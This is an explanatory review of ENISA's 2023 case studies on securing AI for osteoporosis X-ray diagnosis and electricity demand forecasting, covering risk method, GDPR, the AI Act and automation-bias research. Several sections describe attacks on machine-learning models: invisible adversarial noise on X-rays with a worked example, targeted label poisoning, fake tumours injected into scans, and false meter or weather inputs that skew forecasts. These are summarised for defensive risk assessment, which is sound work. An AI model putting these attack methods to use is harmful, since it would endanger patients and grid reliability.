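# ENISA's 2023 case studies on cybersecurity and privacy in AI: medical imaging and electricity demand forecasting

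## The two reports and the method they share

In June 2023 the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), which supports member states and EU bodies on digital security, published two case studies under the main title *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI*. They share a method and much of the same wording but study different systems. In the medical imaging study, a radiology practice uses a model that estimates from an X-ray the probability that a patient has osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. In the electricity grid study, a national supplier uses two models to forecast the next day's renewable production and consumer demand.

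Monika Adamczyk, Apostolos Malatras and Ioannis Agrafiotis edited both reports. The practice and the supplier they describe are fictional. ENISA composed each scenario, meaning the system with its people, data, models and equipment, from its own earlier work, legislation and desk research. ENISA states in the legal notice that the reports represent its own views, are for information only and have no regulatory force. It also warns that other algorithms might suit the tasks better, that every organisation must redo the privacy analysis for its own situation, and that general security standards such as ISO 27001 still apply. The reports are best read as worked examples of a way of reasoning. They cannot show that a particular attack or defence works, because ENISA did not build or attack any system.

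### Why ENISA wrote them

ENISA's first report on the subject, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, appeared in December 2020 and mapped the threats to AI systems. According to the European Commission's blog post *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, this mapping showed a particular need to protect machine-learning systems against manipulated inputs and training data. ENISA addressed that need a year later in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. It reviewed the academic literature, collected security measures that apply only to machine learning, and matched them to the weaknesses that attackers exploit. An ad hoc working group supported the work. Its members include officials of the Commission, Europol and the European Defence Agency, as well as academics and industry experts, according to ENISA's 2021 press release *Artificial Intelligence*.

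ENISA's 2021 review listed many measures but, as ENISA recalls in the imaging report, found no uniform strategy for protecting machine-learning algorithms. Some measures also involved trade-offs between security and performance. ENISA therefore advised organisations to analyse their own AI systems and carry out targeted risk assessments. The two case studies show what such an assessment could look like.

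ENISA published the two case studies together with two other reports, on the day of a conference on AI cybersecurity that it describes in *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?*. One of those other reports, *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), sets out a general framework in three layers: the security of the computers and networks that host an AI system, practices specific to AI, and practices for individual sectors, including energy and health. The case studies seem to illustrate the sectoral layer, although Polemi and Praça do not present them that way. For energy and health, they refer readers to other guides, for instance on smart hospitals and on connected devices in distribution grids. The European Commission does make the connection, explaining that ENISA published the two use cases because each business domain has its own requirements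 and threats.

Polemi and Praça describe an earlier sector study of this kind, a 2021 report on autonomous driving by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre that used five hypothetical attack scenarios. Polemi and Praça also surveyed national authorities, received ten replies and judged the authorities' readiness to be low. None of the ten reported anything specific to AI when asked which cybersecurity metrics AI operators had to use. In most countries, a hospital or utility looking for detailed national guidance in 2023 would have found little.

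### Concepts behind the threat lists

Both scenarios use machine learning, in which software derives a rule from examples. During training, data scientists give the model past cases with known answers, such as X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and the software adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those answers. During inference, the trained model receives a new case and returns an estimate. Attackers can interfere at both stages. Poisoning means altering the training data or labels so that the model learns something wrong. Evasion means altering the input but not the model, for example by adding noise to an X-ray in amounts too small for a radiologist to see. ENISA lists poisoning in both reports and evasion only in the imaging report.

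Most of the privacy threats come from Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under its principles an organisation must:

- have a legal basis for using personal data, treat people fairly and tell them what it does (lawfulness, fairness and transparency);
- use the data only for the purposes it has declared (purpose limitation);
- collect no more than those purposes require (data minimisation);
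- keep the data correct (accuracy);
- keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation);
- protect them against leaks and tampering (integrity and confidentiality).

ENISA turns a principle into a threat by assuming that someone breaches it, as in the entry "No respect of storage limitation". Eight of the 13 threats in the imaging report and six of the ten in the electricity report come from data protection rules and regulators' recommendations in this way. The party at fault is usually the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for it. ENISA's lists therefore include both attacks by outsiders and failings by the organisation that would use the report.

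### From scenario to control

ENISA begins the analysis by describing the system's purpose, the people involved, the data, the algorithms and the equipment. The description follows the data from collection through training to daily use.

It then rates how much the system needs each of four properties on a four-level scale, once for the system as a whole and once for the personal data in it.

| Property | Low | Moderate | High | Critical |
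|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (how soon the service must return) | Within a few days | Within a day | Within half a day | Within a few hours |
| Integrity (how far data and process must stay unaltered) | No need to detect or correct a loss | Staff must detect any degradation | Staff must detect and correct it | No degradation tolerable at any time |
| Confidentiality (who may have access) | Everyone | Internal staff and trusted partners | Employees with a link to the process | A very small number of people |
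| Traceability (what records must exist) | None | Records of actions | Dated records that identify who acted | Time-stamped records with value as legal evidence |

Both reports rate the need for availability as low, because radiologists can read X-rays unaided for a few days and the electricity supplier can go back to its old forecasting process for half a week.

At this stage ENISA also checks whether the law requires a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people whose data the organisation uses. The checklist has nine criteria. The threshold is one criterion in the main text and two in a footnote, but both systems need an assessment either way, because the imaging system meets four criteria and the forecasting system meets three.

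ENISA then names two "feared events" for each scenario, a loss of data integrity and a loss of confidentiality, works out what harm could follow, and lists the threats that could cause it. It rates the severity of each harm from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and each threat takes its severity from the harms ENISA links to it. ENISA uses separate severity scales for organisations and individuals. It based the scale for organisations on a guide by ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, and this scale runs from no operational impact to a threat to the organisation's survival. The scale for individuals follows material from CNIL, the French data protection authority, and runs from inconvenience that people overcome easily to consequences they may never overcome.

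ENISA then links each threat to the vulnerabilities, or weaknesses, that make it possible, and for most vulnerabilities notes the actors and assets involved. Finally, it assigns controls, which are technical or organisational measures that remove a vulnerability or limit the harm. It labels each control as cybersecurity, privacy or both, and comments on how the control may reduce security, privacy or performance.

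For example, in one row of the imaging report, the vulnerability is the lack of a data retention policy, the actor is the medical practice, and the asset is its data. The resulting threat is that the practice keeps patient data for too long, which ENISA links to two high-severity harms: phishing or targeted advertising, and the loss of opportunities such as a loan or a job. The control is a retention policy with a time limit for each type of data. This control reduces the model's performance because data scientists cannot retrain it on deleted images.

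The same row appears in the electricity report, but there ENISA gives a different drawback, that investigators will lack the deleted data when they try to reconstruct a security breach. In the text, ENISA also warns that household data kept too long could, if stolen, lead to burglary, divorce or the loss of a job, a group of harms it rates as high. The summary table links excessive storage only to a feeling of invaded privacy, which ENISA rates as moderate, so a reader who relies on the table alone would underestimate the threat.

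### Severity without likelihood

A risk assessment normally combines estimates of how serious an event would be and how likely it is. The French methods behind ENISA's scales include both, but ENISA adopted only the severity scales. ENISA mentions likelihood in the reports, for example when it writes that a lack of security by design makes all threats more likely, but doesn't estimate it.

For this reason the reports cannot rank risks. The severity ratings also do little to separate the threats. Of the 14 harms ENISA rates across the two reports, nine are high and five moderate, and none is low or critical. Permanent injury to a patient and damage to the practice's reputation both count as high. These ratings would not help a practice with a limited budget decide whether to deal first with a malicious radiologist who falsifies labels or an administrator who accidentally exposes a database.

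Leaving out likelihood is defensible, since an invented organisation has no incident history or known exposure to attackers, and any probability would have been guesswork. ENISA also stresses that every instance is unique, even within one scenario. Still, Polemi and Praça, writing for the same agency in the same month, count measuring risks as part of basic risk management. To set priorities with the method, organisations would first have to add likelihood from their own incident records and threat intelligence.

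### High-risk status under the AI Act

In both reports, ENISA presents its scenario as a closer look at the "high-risk" systems of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act was then still a Commission proposal, dated 21 April 2021. The EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which probably classifies the two scenarios differently.

The case for treating the osteoporosis tool as high-risk is clearer than for the forecasting tool. Article 6(1) of the AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that listed EU product laws require an independent body to assess. One of these laws, the Medical Device Regulation, places software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, which normally means an independent assessment. A score that helps a radiologist detect osteoporosis fits that description, so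 a commercial version of the tool would very probably be high-risk. However, the practice in the scenario adapts the model for its own use, and the Regulation has a lighter regime for devices that health institutions make and use in-house. Whether the practice could rely on that regime, and what would then follow under the AI Act, is less certain.

The relevant provision for the forecasting system is Annex III, which covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of electricity. Recital 55 describes these as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A tool that helps staff plan the next day's generation does not obviously provide such protection. ENISA rates a disruption of electricity production as a high-severity harm, which supports strict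 treatment. But it also describes the models as an aid to staff who have other indicators and could manage without the forecasts for half a week, so the system may well fall outside the high-risk category.

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated version of the Act gives the dates in force.

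### Later work at ENISA

ENISA compared use cases again in a feasibility study on cybersecurity certification for AI. In *AI and Cybersecurity*, a set of slides from January of that year, Pascu (2025) listed ways the use cases differ, including regulatory requirements, threat landscape, operational environment and data sensitivity. The study covered only cybersecurity, whereas the 2023 case studies had also covered privacy. Pascu named developing guidelines for assessing the risks of "case specific AI systems" among the prerequisites for certification. ENISA evidently still considered such guidance unfinished nineteen months after the two case studies.

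## The osteoporosis diagnosis case

The fictional practice wants to reduce the time a radiologist spends on an X-ray when osteoporosis is suspected, and to improve diagnosis. The first aim stems from a shortage of staff. ENISA cites a report by the Royal College of Radiologists that 230,000 National Health Service patients in Britain waited more than a month for X-ray results in 2016.

### The path of one X-ray

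The scanner sends the image by cable to an on-site computer called the "X-ray computer-aided diagnostic system". The radiologist types in the patient's name, age, sex and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). The computer then sends everything except the name to a model on a rented cloud server. The model returns a probability that the patient has osteoporosis. The radiologist makes the diagnosis from the image and the probability.

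The practice keeps three separate databases, all with the same cloud provider.

| Database | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Former patients' X-rays with radiologists' labels, age, sex and BMI | Building the model |
| Retraining | New patients' X-rays, age, sex and BMI, with the model's probability and the radiologist's diagnosis | Monitoring the model and retraining it when its accuracy drops |
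| Patient files | New patients' names, X-rays, age and BMI, with the model's probability | Checking the radiologist's diagnosis in a legal dispute |

Only the third database contains names, which makes it the most sensitive of the three, although the model can run without it.

### The model

The model is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image to detect patterns such as edges and textures, then combines them layer by layer into more complex ones. Training such a network from scratch takes more images and computing power than a medical practice has. The practice therefore downloads a network that a large technology company has already trained on a public image collection, and retrains only the last layers on its own X-rays. The patient's age, sex and BMI enter just before the final layer, which produces one score for "osteoporosis" and one for "normal". A function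 called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Data scientists use 80% of the X-rays for training, 10% for validation (adjusting the settings) and 10% for the final test. ENISA describes this split as random in the text, but says in a summary table that the test uses the most recent 10%. Testing on the most recent X-rays is the better check, because a model in daily use always processes X-rays from newer patients, and perhaps newer scanners, than those it was trained on. The data scientists give priority to recall, the share of actual osteoporosis cases that the model finds, because radiologists would rather look into a false alarm than miss the disease.

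Two features of this design make the probability less reliable than it looks. Doctors normally confirm osteoporosis with a bone density scan, but in the scenario radiologists label the images by eye. The model can only learn to imitate their judgement, and the test will not reveal errors that the radiologists share. ENISA also wants equal numbers of healthy and diseased images in the training data, which makes the probability too high if the disease is rarer among real patients. If one patient in ten has it, an output of 0.73 would correspond to a true probability of only about 0.23, unless the data scientists correct for the difference.

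### The ratings and the 13 threats

ENISA gives the same four ratings to the whole system and to the personal data in it. It rates availability low, since radiologists can manage without the model. Integrity is critical because altered data could lead to a wrong diagnosis and wrong treatment. Confidentiality is also critical because these are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data. Traceability is high because the practice must be able to attribute every action to a person, particularly if a case goes to court.

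The 13 threats fall into three groups according to what goes wrong:

- **The model gives a wrong answer:** evasion, poisoning, inaccurate data, and a model that is biased or unsuited to the task.
- **Patient data leak:** data disclosure and human error.
- **The practice misuses data:** unlawful processing, unfair processing, lack of transparency, use for another purpose, collecting too much, and keeping it too long.

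The remaining threat is compromise of the system's components, which can cause both wrong answers and leaks. An attacker might guess a password or exploit a software flaw to enter the data store or model server, then copy the data or change the model.

ENISA considers a direct evasion attack possible only for someone who has already broken into the scanner or its software. The attacker then adds invisible noise to the image, which makes the model return a wrong probability. A radiologist who relies on that probability misses the disease or treats a healthy patient.

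An illustrative calculation shows how invisible noise can have a large effect. Let *a* be the model's score for osteoporosis and *b* its score for normal. Softmax gives the probability of osteoporosis as eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker changes each pixel by 0.004, about one step on a scale of 256 shades of grey, always in the direction that favours "normal". Because the changes all favour the same result, their small effects add up. If a full unit of brightness in one pixel shifts the gap between the scores by 0.05 on average, the total shift is 10,000 × 0.004 × 0.05 = 2. The gap goes from +1 to −1, and the probability of osteoporosis falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

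In a poisoning attack, a radiologist the practice trusts maliciously mislabels training images, and the model repeats the error on later patients. ENISA suggests the radiologist might be motivated by prejudice against a group of patients, fear of losing work to AI, or money from a competing practice.

Patient files can leak if a network administrator exposes the database by mistake, an attacker installs spyware on the diagnostic computer, or someone copies the data from a poorly protected cloud provider. Radiologists may also type patient details into unprotected text files of their own. Thieves could use the data for phishing, and an insurer or lender who learned of the illness might turn the patient down. ENISA mentions these harms to patients in the text, but its summary table links data disclosure only to lawsuits and reputational damage for the practice.

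Even without an attack, the model will probably miss more cases in one sex if the training images represent that sex poorly. ENISA gives the example of a model that works better for men than for women. The reverse seems at least as likely, because osteoporosis is much more common in women and the practice's archive would contain few men who have it. ENISA rates the severity as moderate if the bias comes under "unfair processing", which leads to a feeling of infringed rights, and as high if it is a fault in the trained model, which can lead to physical injury.

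### How well the radiologist's check protects patients

ENISA argues that a wrong output does less harm because the model only assists the radiologist, who also draws on medical knowledge and experience. But it also warns of automation bias, in which radiologists trust the output too much and gradually lose their own skill, and describes this as a medium-term problem. Experiments, most of them on mammograms (breast X-rays), suggest that radiologists trust the output too much from the start.

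Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how much worse radiologists do with a wrong suggestion than with none.

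Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that second comparison. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% in cases where the software had missed a cancer. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% to 39% where the software had raised a false alarm. The team chose the cases to include many software errors, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is unknown.

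AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the team concluded manufacturers should give priority to avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. This supports the emphasis on recall in the osteoporosis model. It also means that radiologists are least likely to catch an attack that lowers the model's predicted probability of osteoporosis for a patient who has it.

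False alarms may also mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the software falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. The closest counterpart to the probability score in ENISA's scenario is in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study in which trainee radiologists received estimates of cancer risk. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was right and in 67.3% when it was wrong, and accuracy fell mainly among those early in their training.

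Showing the probability only after the radiologist has formed an opinion may not help much. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed their minds towards it in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading. The study had only six readers and far more AI errors than a real product would make, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

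Other research suggests the opposite, that clinicians can be more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In a Swedish screening trial of about 55,000 women, the AI worked as an independent third reader beside two radiologists. Clinicians called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, according to DOTmed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when the wrong first opinion came from AI rather than from a colleague. In both cases, the AI was a separate reader whose opinion others reviewed. In ENISA's scenario, one radiologist sees the image and the probability together, as in the experiments that found strong bias, so the practice should not count on this scepticism.

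The evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths, and is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

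Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small effect, since some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. If radiologists lose skill while they use the tool, the reason for the low availability rating is weaker, because their unaided skill would be lowest when the model failed.

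Automation bias could also make the model worse. The radiologist's diagnosis goes into the retraining database, and ENISA suggests monitoring the model by comparing its outputs with radiologists' findings. If a radiologist accepts a wrong probability, the error becomes a training label and appears as a correct answer in the comparison.

### What attackers would need

Researchers have shown that evasion works on medical images. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images* (Zhou et al., 2021) reports that altered mammograms fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly. Five radiologists who looked for the altered images spotted between 29% and 71% of them.

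An attacker without a copy of the practice's model may still be able to build a substitute, work out the alterations on it and use them against the real one. Bortsova and colleagues studied such attacks in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, also from 2021. They found that the attacks carried over much better when both models started from the same kind of public pre-training, and less well when the models had learned from different data. The downloaded network that makes the osteoporosis tool affordable therefore also makes it easier to attack, although the practice's private X-rays offer some protection.

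ENISA points out that the attacker still has to get the altered image into the system. *CT-GAN*, a 2019 paper by Mirsky and colleagues, showed that this can be easy. With a hospital's permission, they connected a small computer to a CT scanner's network and intercepted the scans. They also used AI to add and remove lung tumours in scans, which deceived both experienced radiologists and diagnostic software. An attacker with access to the scanner's network has little reason to use invisible noise, since a convincing fake misleads both the model and the doctor.

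A poisoning attack requires access to the labels. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2024 study of chest X-ray models, Kulkarni and colleagues changed the training labels for chosen patient groups, defined by sex and age. The models then missed more disease in the targeted group, but their overall performance barely changed. This attack closely matches ENISA's scenario of a prejudiced radiologist, and a practice that monitored only overall accuracy would not notice it.

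### What was happening in hospitals

All of these attacks took place in experiments. *ENISA Threat Landscape: Health Sector*, published in July 2023, a month after the case studies, examined real incidents. It covered 215 that were publicly reported in the EU and neighbouring countries between January 2021 and March 2023. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, accounted for 54% of them, and 43% of the ransomware incidents also involved a breach or theft of data. The report did not list evasion or poisoning among the threats it recorded.

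Their absence is weak evidence that they never happened, because few hospitals relied on AI at the time and a subtly altered X-ray would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis. But for a practice with limited money, the count is a good reason to secure the patient files and the network first. It also exposes a gap in the low availability rating, which is based on the assumption that only the model fails and radiologists can still read images. Ransomware could lock the images too.

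### Anonymised or pseudonymised?

ENISA calls the former patients' X-rays "anonymised" in its list of actors and its summary of the model's life cycle, but "pseudonymised" in its data table, privacy requirements and recommended controls. The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, which can no longer be linked to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. It does apply to pseudonymised data, which have a code instead of a name and can still be linked back to a person by someone with separately held information.

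The procedure ENISA describes is pseudonymisation. It replaces first names and surnames with random numbers and keeps a separate database that matches the numbers to the names.

The EU Court of Justice clarified the status of such data on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had passed coded comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. They are personal data for a recipient who could reasonably identify the people, and they remain so for the organisation that holds the key. That organisation must tell the people concerned who will receive their data, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in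 the same way as the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, had been stricter in its draft guidelines of January 2025, treating coded data as personal even when somebody else holds the key.

The osteoporosis practice holds the key, so the training database contains personal data under either view. The ruling might help an outside research group that received only the coded images. It is unlikely to help the cloud provider, which processes the data on the practice's behalf and also stores the named patient files. New patients' X-rays are stored in both the retraining database and their patient files, so anyone with access to both could match them without the key.

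A medical practice that relied on the label "anonymised" might keep the old X-rays indefinitely, leave them out of its impact assessment and never tell former patients that it was using their images to train a model. Each would probably breach the GDPR.

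## The electricity demand forecasting case

The fictional supplier wants to use less fossil fuel without risking a shortage. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, so each day staff must schedule enough conventional generation for the next day to cover the difference between forecast consumption and forecast renewable output. ENISA gives the supplier the roles of producer, network operator and market operator, which separate companies hold in many countries. Combining these roles makes it simpler to determine who is responsible when data are wrong.

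### From the meter to the dashboard

A smart meter in each home or business records consumption and sends its readings along the power lines to a concentrator, a device at a local substation that gathers readings from many meters. There the readings are still linked to the customer's name, address, telephone number and meter number. Data engineers remove these details, add up the readings and forward only the total and the city's name to a central data store on the supplier's premises. The supplier adds weather forecasts, population statistics and calendars of holidays and events from public sources, and equipment data from its own maintenance records.

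The models run on the supplier's own servers. Staff see the forecasts on a dashboard, then decide whether to start conventional plants or store surplus renewable energy.

Suppose the models forecast demand of 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) for the next day and renewable output of 400 MWh, so staff schedule 600 MWh of conventional generation. If poisoned data make the demand forecast 5% too high, at 1,050 MWh, staff schedule 650 MWh, which is 8.3% too much. The percentage grows because the whole error falls on conventional plants. With 800 MWh of renewable output, only 200 MWh of conventional generation would be needed, and the same 50 MWh error would be 25%.

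### The two models

A recurrent neural network forecasts renewable output from sunlight, cloud cover, wind speed, past output and the characteristics of the solar panels and wind turbines. This type of network reads a series of values in order and uses a summary of the earlier ones in each new estimate.

For consumption, ENISA chose a statistical model called SARIMAX, because demand follows regular patterns and does not need a neural network. The model forecasts demand as a weighted sum of several elements:

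- recent consumption (AR, for autoregressive);
- recent forecast errors (MA, for moving average);
- consumption at the same point in earlier cycles, such as the same day last week (S, for seasonal);
- outside variables, such as holidays and population (X, for exogenous).

The remaining letter, I, stands for "integrated", which means the model can work with changes in consumption instead of levels. This helps when demand has a trend.

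Data scientists train the models on 70% of the historical data, use 15% for validation and test on the most recent 15%. An automated process then retrains both models every week. Weekly retraining keeps the models up to date with changes in demand, but it also lets poisoned data reach them within days, possibly before anyone has looked at the data.

### The ratings

ENISA's ratings for the whole system and for the personal data in it differ in one place.

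| Property | Whole system | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Low | Low |
| Integrity | Critical | Low |
| Confidentiality | Critical | Critical |
| Traceability | High | High |

Integrity is critical for the grid because altered data could lead the supplier to produce far too much or too little electricity. A missing forecast is less dangerous than a wrong one, since staff notice that it is missing and return to the old process.

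ENISA rates integrity low for consumers because only summed data leave the concentrator and billing is outside the scenario. But its threat list includes a supplier that changes customers' bills based on the forecasts, a harm it rates as high. A real supplier that used the same meters for billing could not adopt the low rating, because a false reading would cost the customer money.

### How the threats would unfold

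Four of the ten threats are attacks or mistakes: compromise of the system's components, poisoning, human error and data disclosure. The other six are the same kinds of data misuse as in the imaging report, including unlawful processing and keeping data too long.

**Malware in the meters.** An attacker spreads malware from meter to meter and makes the meters overstate consumption. The concentrators add the false readings to their totals, which enter the consumption history. Once the model is retrained on that history, it overestimates demand. A single compromised meter would have little effect, although ENISA writes that the attacker might compromise "one or more". If each household uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, an attacker who doubles the readings needs 5,000 meters to add the 50 MWh in the example above.

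An attacker takes over the online service that supplies the weather data and raises the forecast wind speed. Wind power grows with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast 5% too high raises expected output by about 16% for turbines running below full capacity. If wind provides 200 of the 400 MWh of renewable output, the forecast includes about 32 MWh that the turbines won't produce. Staff then schedule 568 MWh of conventional generation when they need 600.

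An attacker could break into the concentrator by tampering with it at the substation or by reaching it over the supplier's network through a smart meter. The device stores names, addresses and individual readings until it deletes them. Low consumption suggests that nobody is home, so a burglar could use daily readings to work out which families are on holiday, and hourly readings to work out when people leave for work.

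A data engineer mistakenly forwards the readings to the central store without summing them or removing the names. Everyone with access to that store can see individual households' readings, and a later leak would expose those households to the same harms as a break-in at the concentrator.

ENISA explains this last chain in the text but leaves human error out of the table that links threats to harms. The table also links data disclosure only to reputational harm for the supplier, although the text names burglary, divorce and job loss as possible results.

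### False inputs to a finished model

ENISA does not list evasion among the ten threats and gives no reason. It covers part of the problem under compromise of components, since an attacker who controls a meter or a weather feed can change the data. But it recommends checks on incoming data only as a defence against poisoning, and a forecasting model can go wrong even if its training data was not poisoned.

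False meter readings can distort the demand forecast without changing the model's weights. In a simplified version of the model, tomorrow's forecast is 0.6 times today's consumption plus 0.4 times consumption on the same weekday last week. If both were 1,000 MWh, the forecast is 1,000 MWh. If the meters overstate today's consumption by 5%, the forecast rises to 0.6 × 1,050 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,030 MWh. After a week of such readings, both terms are 5% too high and the forecast reaches 1,050 MWh.

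The same false readings are therefore an evasion attack on the first day and a poisoning attack at the next retraining. Monitoring might miss both attacks. ENISA wants the supplier to compare forecasts with actual data, but if those data come from the infected meters, they will agree with the inflated forecast. To detect the attacks, the supplier would also have to compare the readings with the electricity it delivered.

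Researchers had demonstrated evasion on demand forecasts four years before ENISA's report. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent neural network to forecast Swiss demand, which normally lies between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts (MW). The network's average error was 1.58%. The attacker could not see inside the model but could send it queries, and moved each temperature input slightly up and down to learn which changes affected the forecast most. False temperatures within 1°F (0.6°C) of the true ones shifted some forecasts by more than 500 MW, or at least 5% of normal demand. With changes of up to 5°F, errors exceeded 1,200 MW.

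Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule power plants on a small standard test grid. The grid never had to cut off customers with true forecasts, but it did on more than 100 of 122 days when an attacker who knew its layout changed the temperature data by up to 5°F. The simulated operator kept a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand and accepted every forecast, so these figures overstate the danger to a supplier whose staff check the result against other indicators.

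This attack would not work on ENISA's demand model as described, because temperature is not among its inputs. The omission is odd, since heating and cooling drive much of electricity demand. A real supplier would probably include temperature and so be exposed to the attack. In ENISA's scenario, the weather data go into the renewable model, where an attacker could use the same method to raise or lower expected output.

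The margin for error is smallest after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a local network that had split into four microgrids, small sections that run on their own. Altering four weather values was enough to stop the recovery of one microgrid with 81% of its load still disconnected. The other three were left with 22%, 1% and none of their load disconnected. At the stage where the worst-hit microgrid failed, actual demand was 2,844 kilowatts and the attacked forecast was 2,822, a gap of less than 1%. The failure had more to do with how little spare capacity that microgrid had than with the size of the forecasting error.

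Newer forecasting models have the same weakness. Some suppliers can now buy access to large models that forecast from a customer's past data without special training. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, tested a way to detect false inputs to three such models. They split a series of readings into two shorter ones, for example by taking every second value, and compared the forecasts. Unaltered data give similar forecasts, but an attacker's changes work on the full series and tend to lose their effect on the shorter ones, so the forecasts diverge.

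Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, tried to repair altered data as well as detect it. Their best detector scored above 0.91 in every test, on a scale where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. The repair step reduced the error in the altered inputs by up to 83%, and both steps together took about 8 milliseconds. The repair relies on a similar stretch of clean readings from the same user. ENISA's supplier deletes individual readings after summing them, so it could repair only totals this way.

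An attacker might not have to tamper with the supplier's weather feed. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes an attack on the kind of AI model behind GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecaster. Changing about 0.1% of the measurements in the model's input made it predict extreme weather that was not coming. In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues also steered AI weather forecasts towards chosen targets with small changes to the starting data. A supplier that received such a forecast over a secure connection would still be using false data.

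All of this evidence comes from experiments and simulations. In the 2016 blackout in Ukraine, which Shi and colleagues cite as a warning, the attackers used malware to send commands to grid equipment, so they didn't need to deceive a forecaster. An attacker with that much access has quicker ways to cause a power cut than evasion. Evasion matters more for attackers who control only a weather service or some of the meters, and ENISA's scenario depends on both.

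### Shortage or surplus

ENISA considers underproduction the worst outcome, because the supplier could then not meet demand. Its poisoning example, however, leads to overproduction. The infected meters make the model overestimate consumption, so the supplier would schedule too much conventional generation, waste fuel and perhaps have to switch off wind turbines. This would be expensive and defeat the purpose of the system.

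*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates two separate data poisoning attacks, one that raises past consumption figures to cause economic loss and one that lowers them to cause blackouts. Both attacks are realistic enough to plan for. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes an experiment in which false consumption data, false temperatures and the two combined all damaged forecasts, even with detectors in place.

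An attacker who wanted to cause a shortage in ENISA's scenario would make the meters underreport consumption or the weather feed overstate the wind forecast. ENISA's example of a suspicious value is an "abnormally high" one, so a supplier that followed it literally might look only for high readings. Low readings are harder to judge, because an empty house also produces them.

### Hourly forecasts from daily readings

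The supplier plans to forecast demand for every hour of the next day, but by default it collects only one reading per household per day, on the basis of its legitimate interest. It needs the customer's consent for hourly or half-hourly readings. ENISA does not explain how the model can learn an hourly pattern if most customers refuse.

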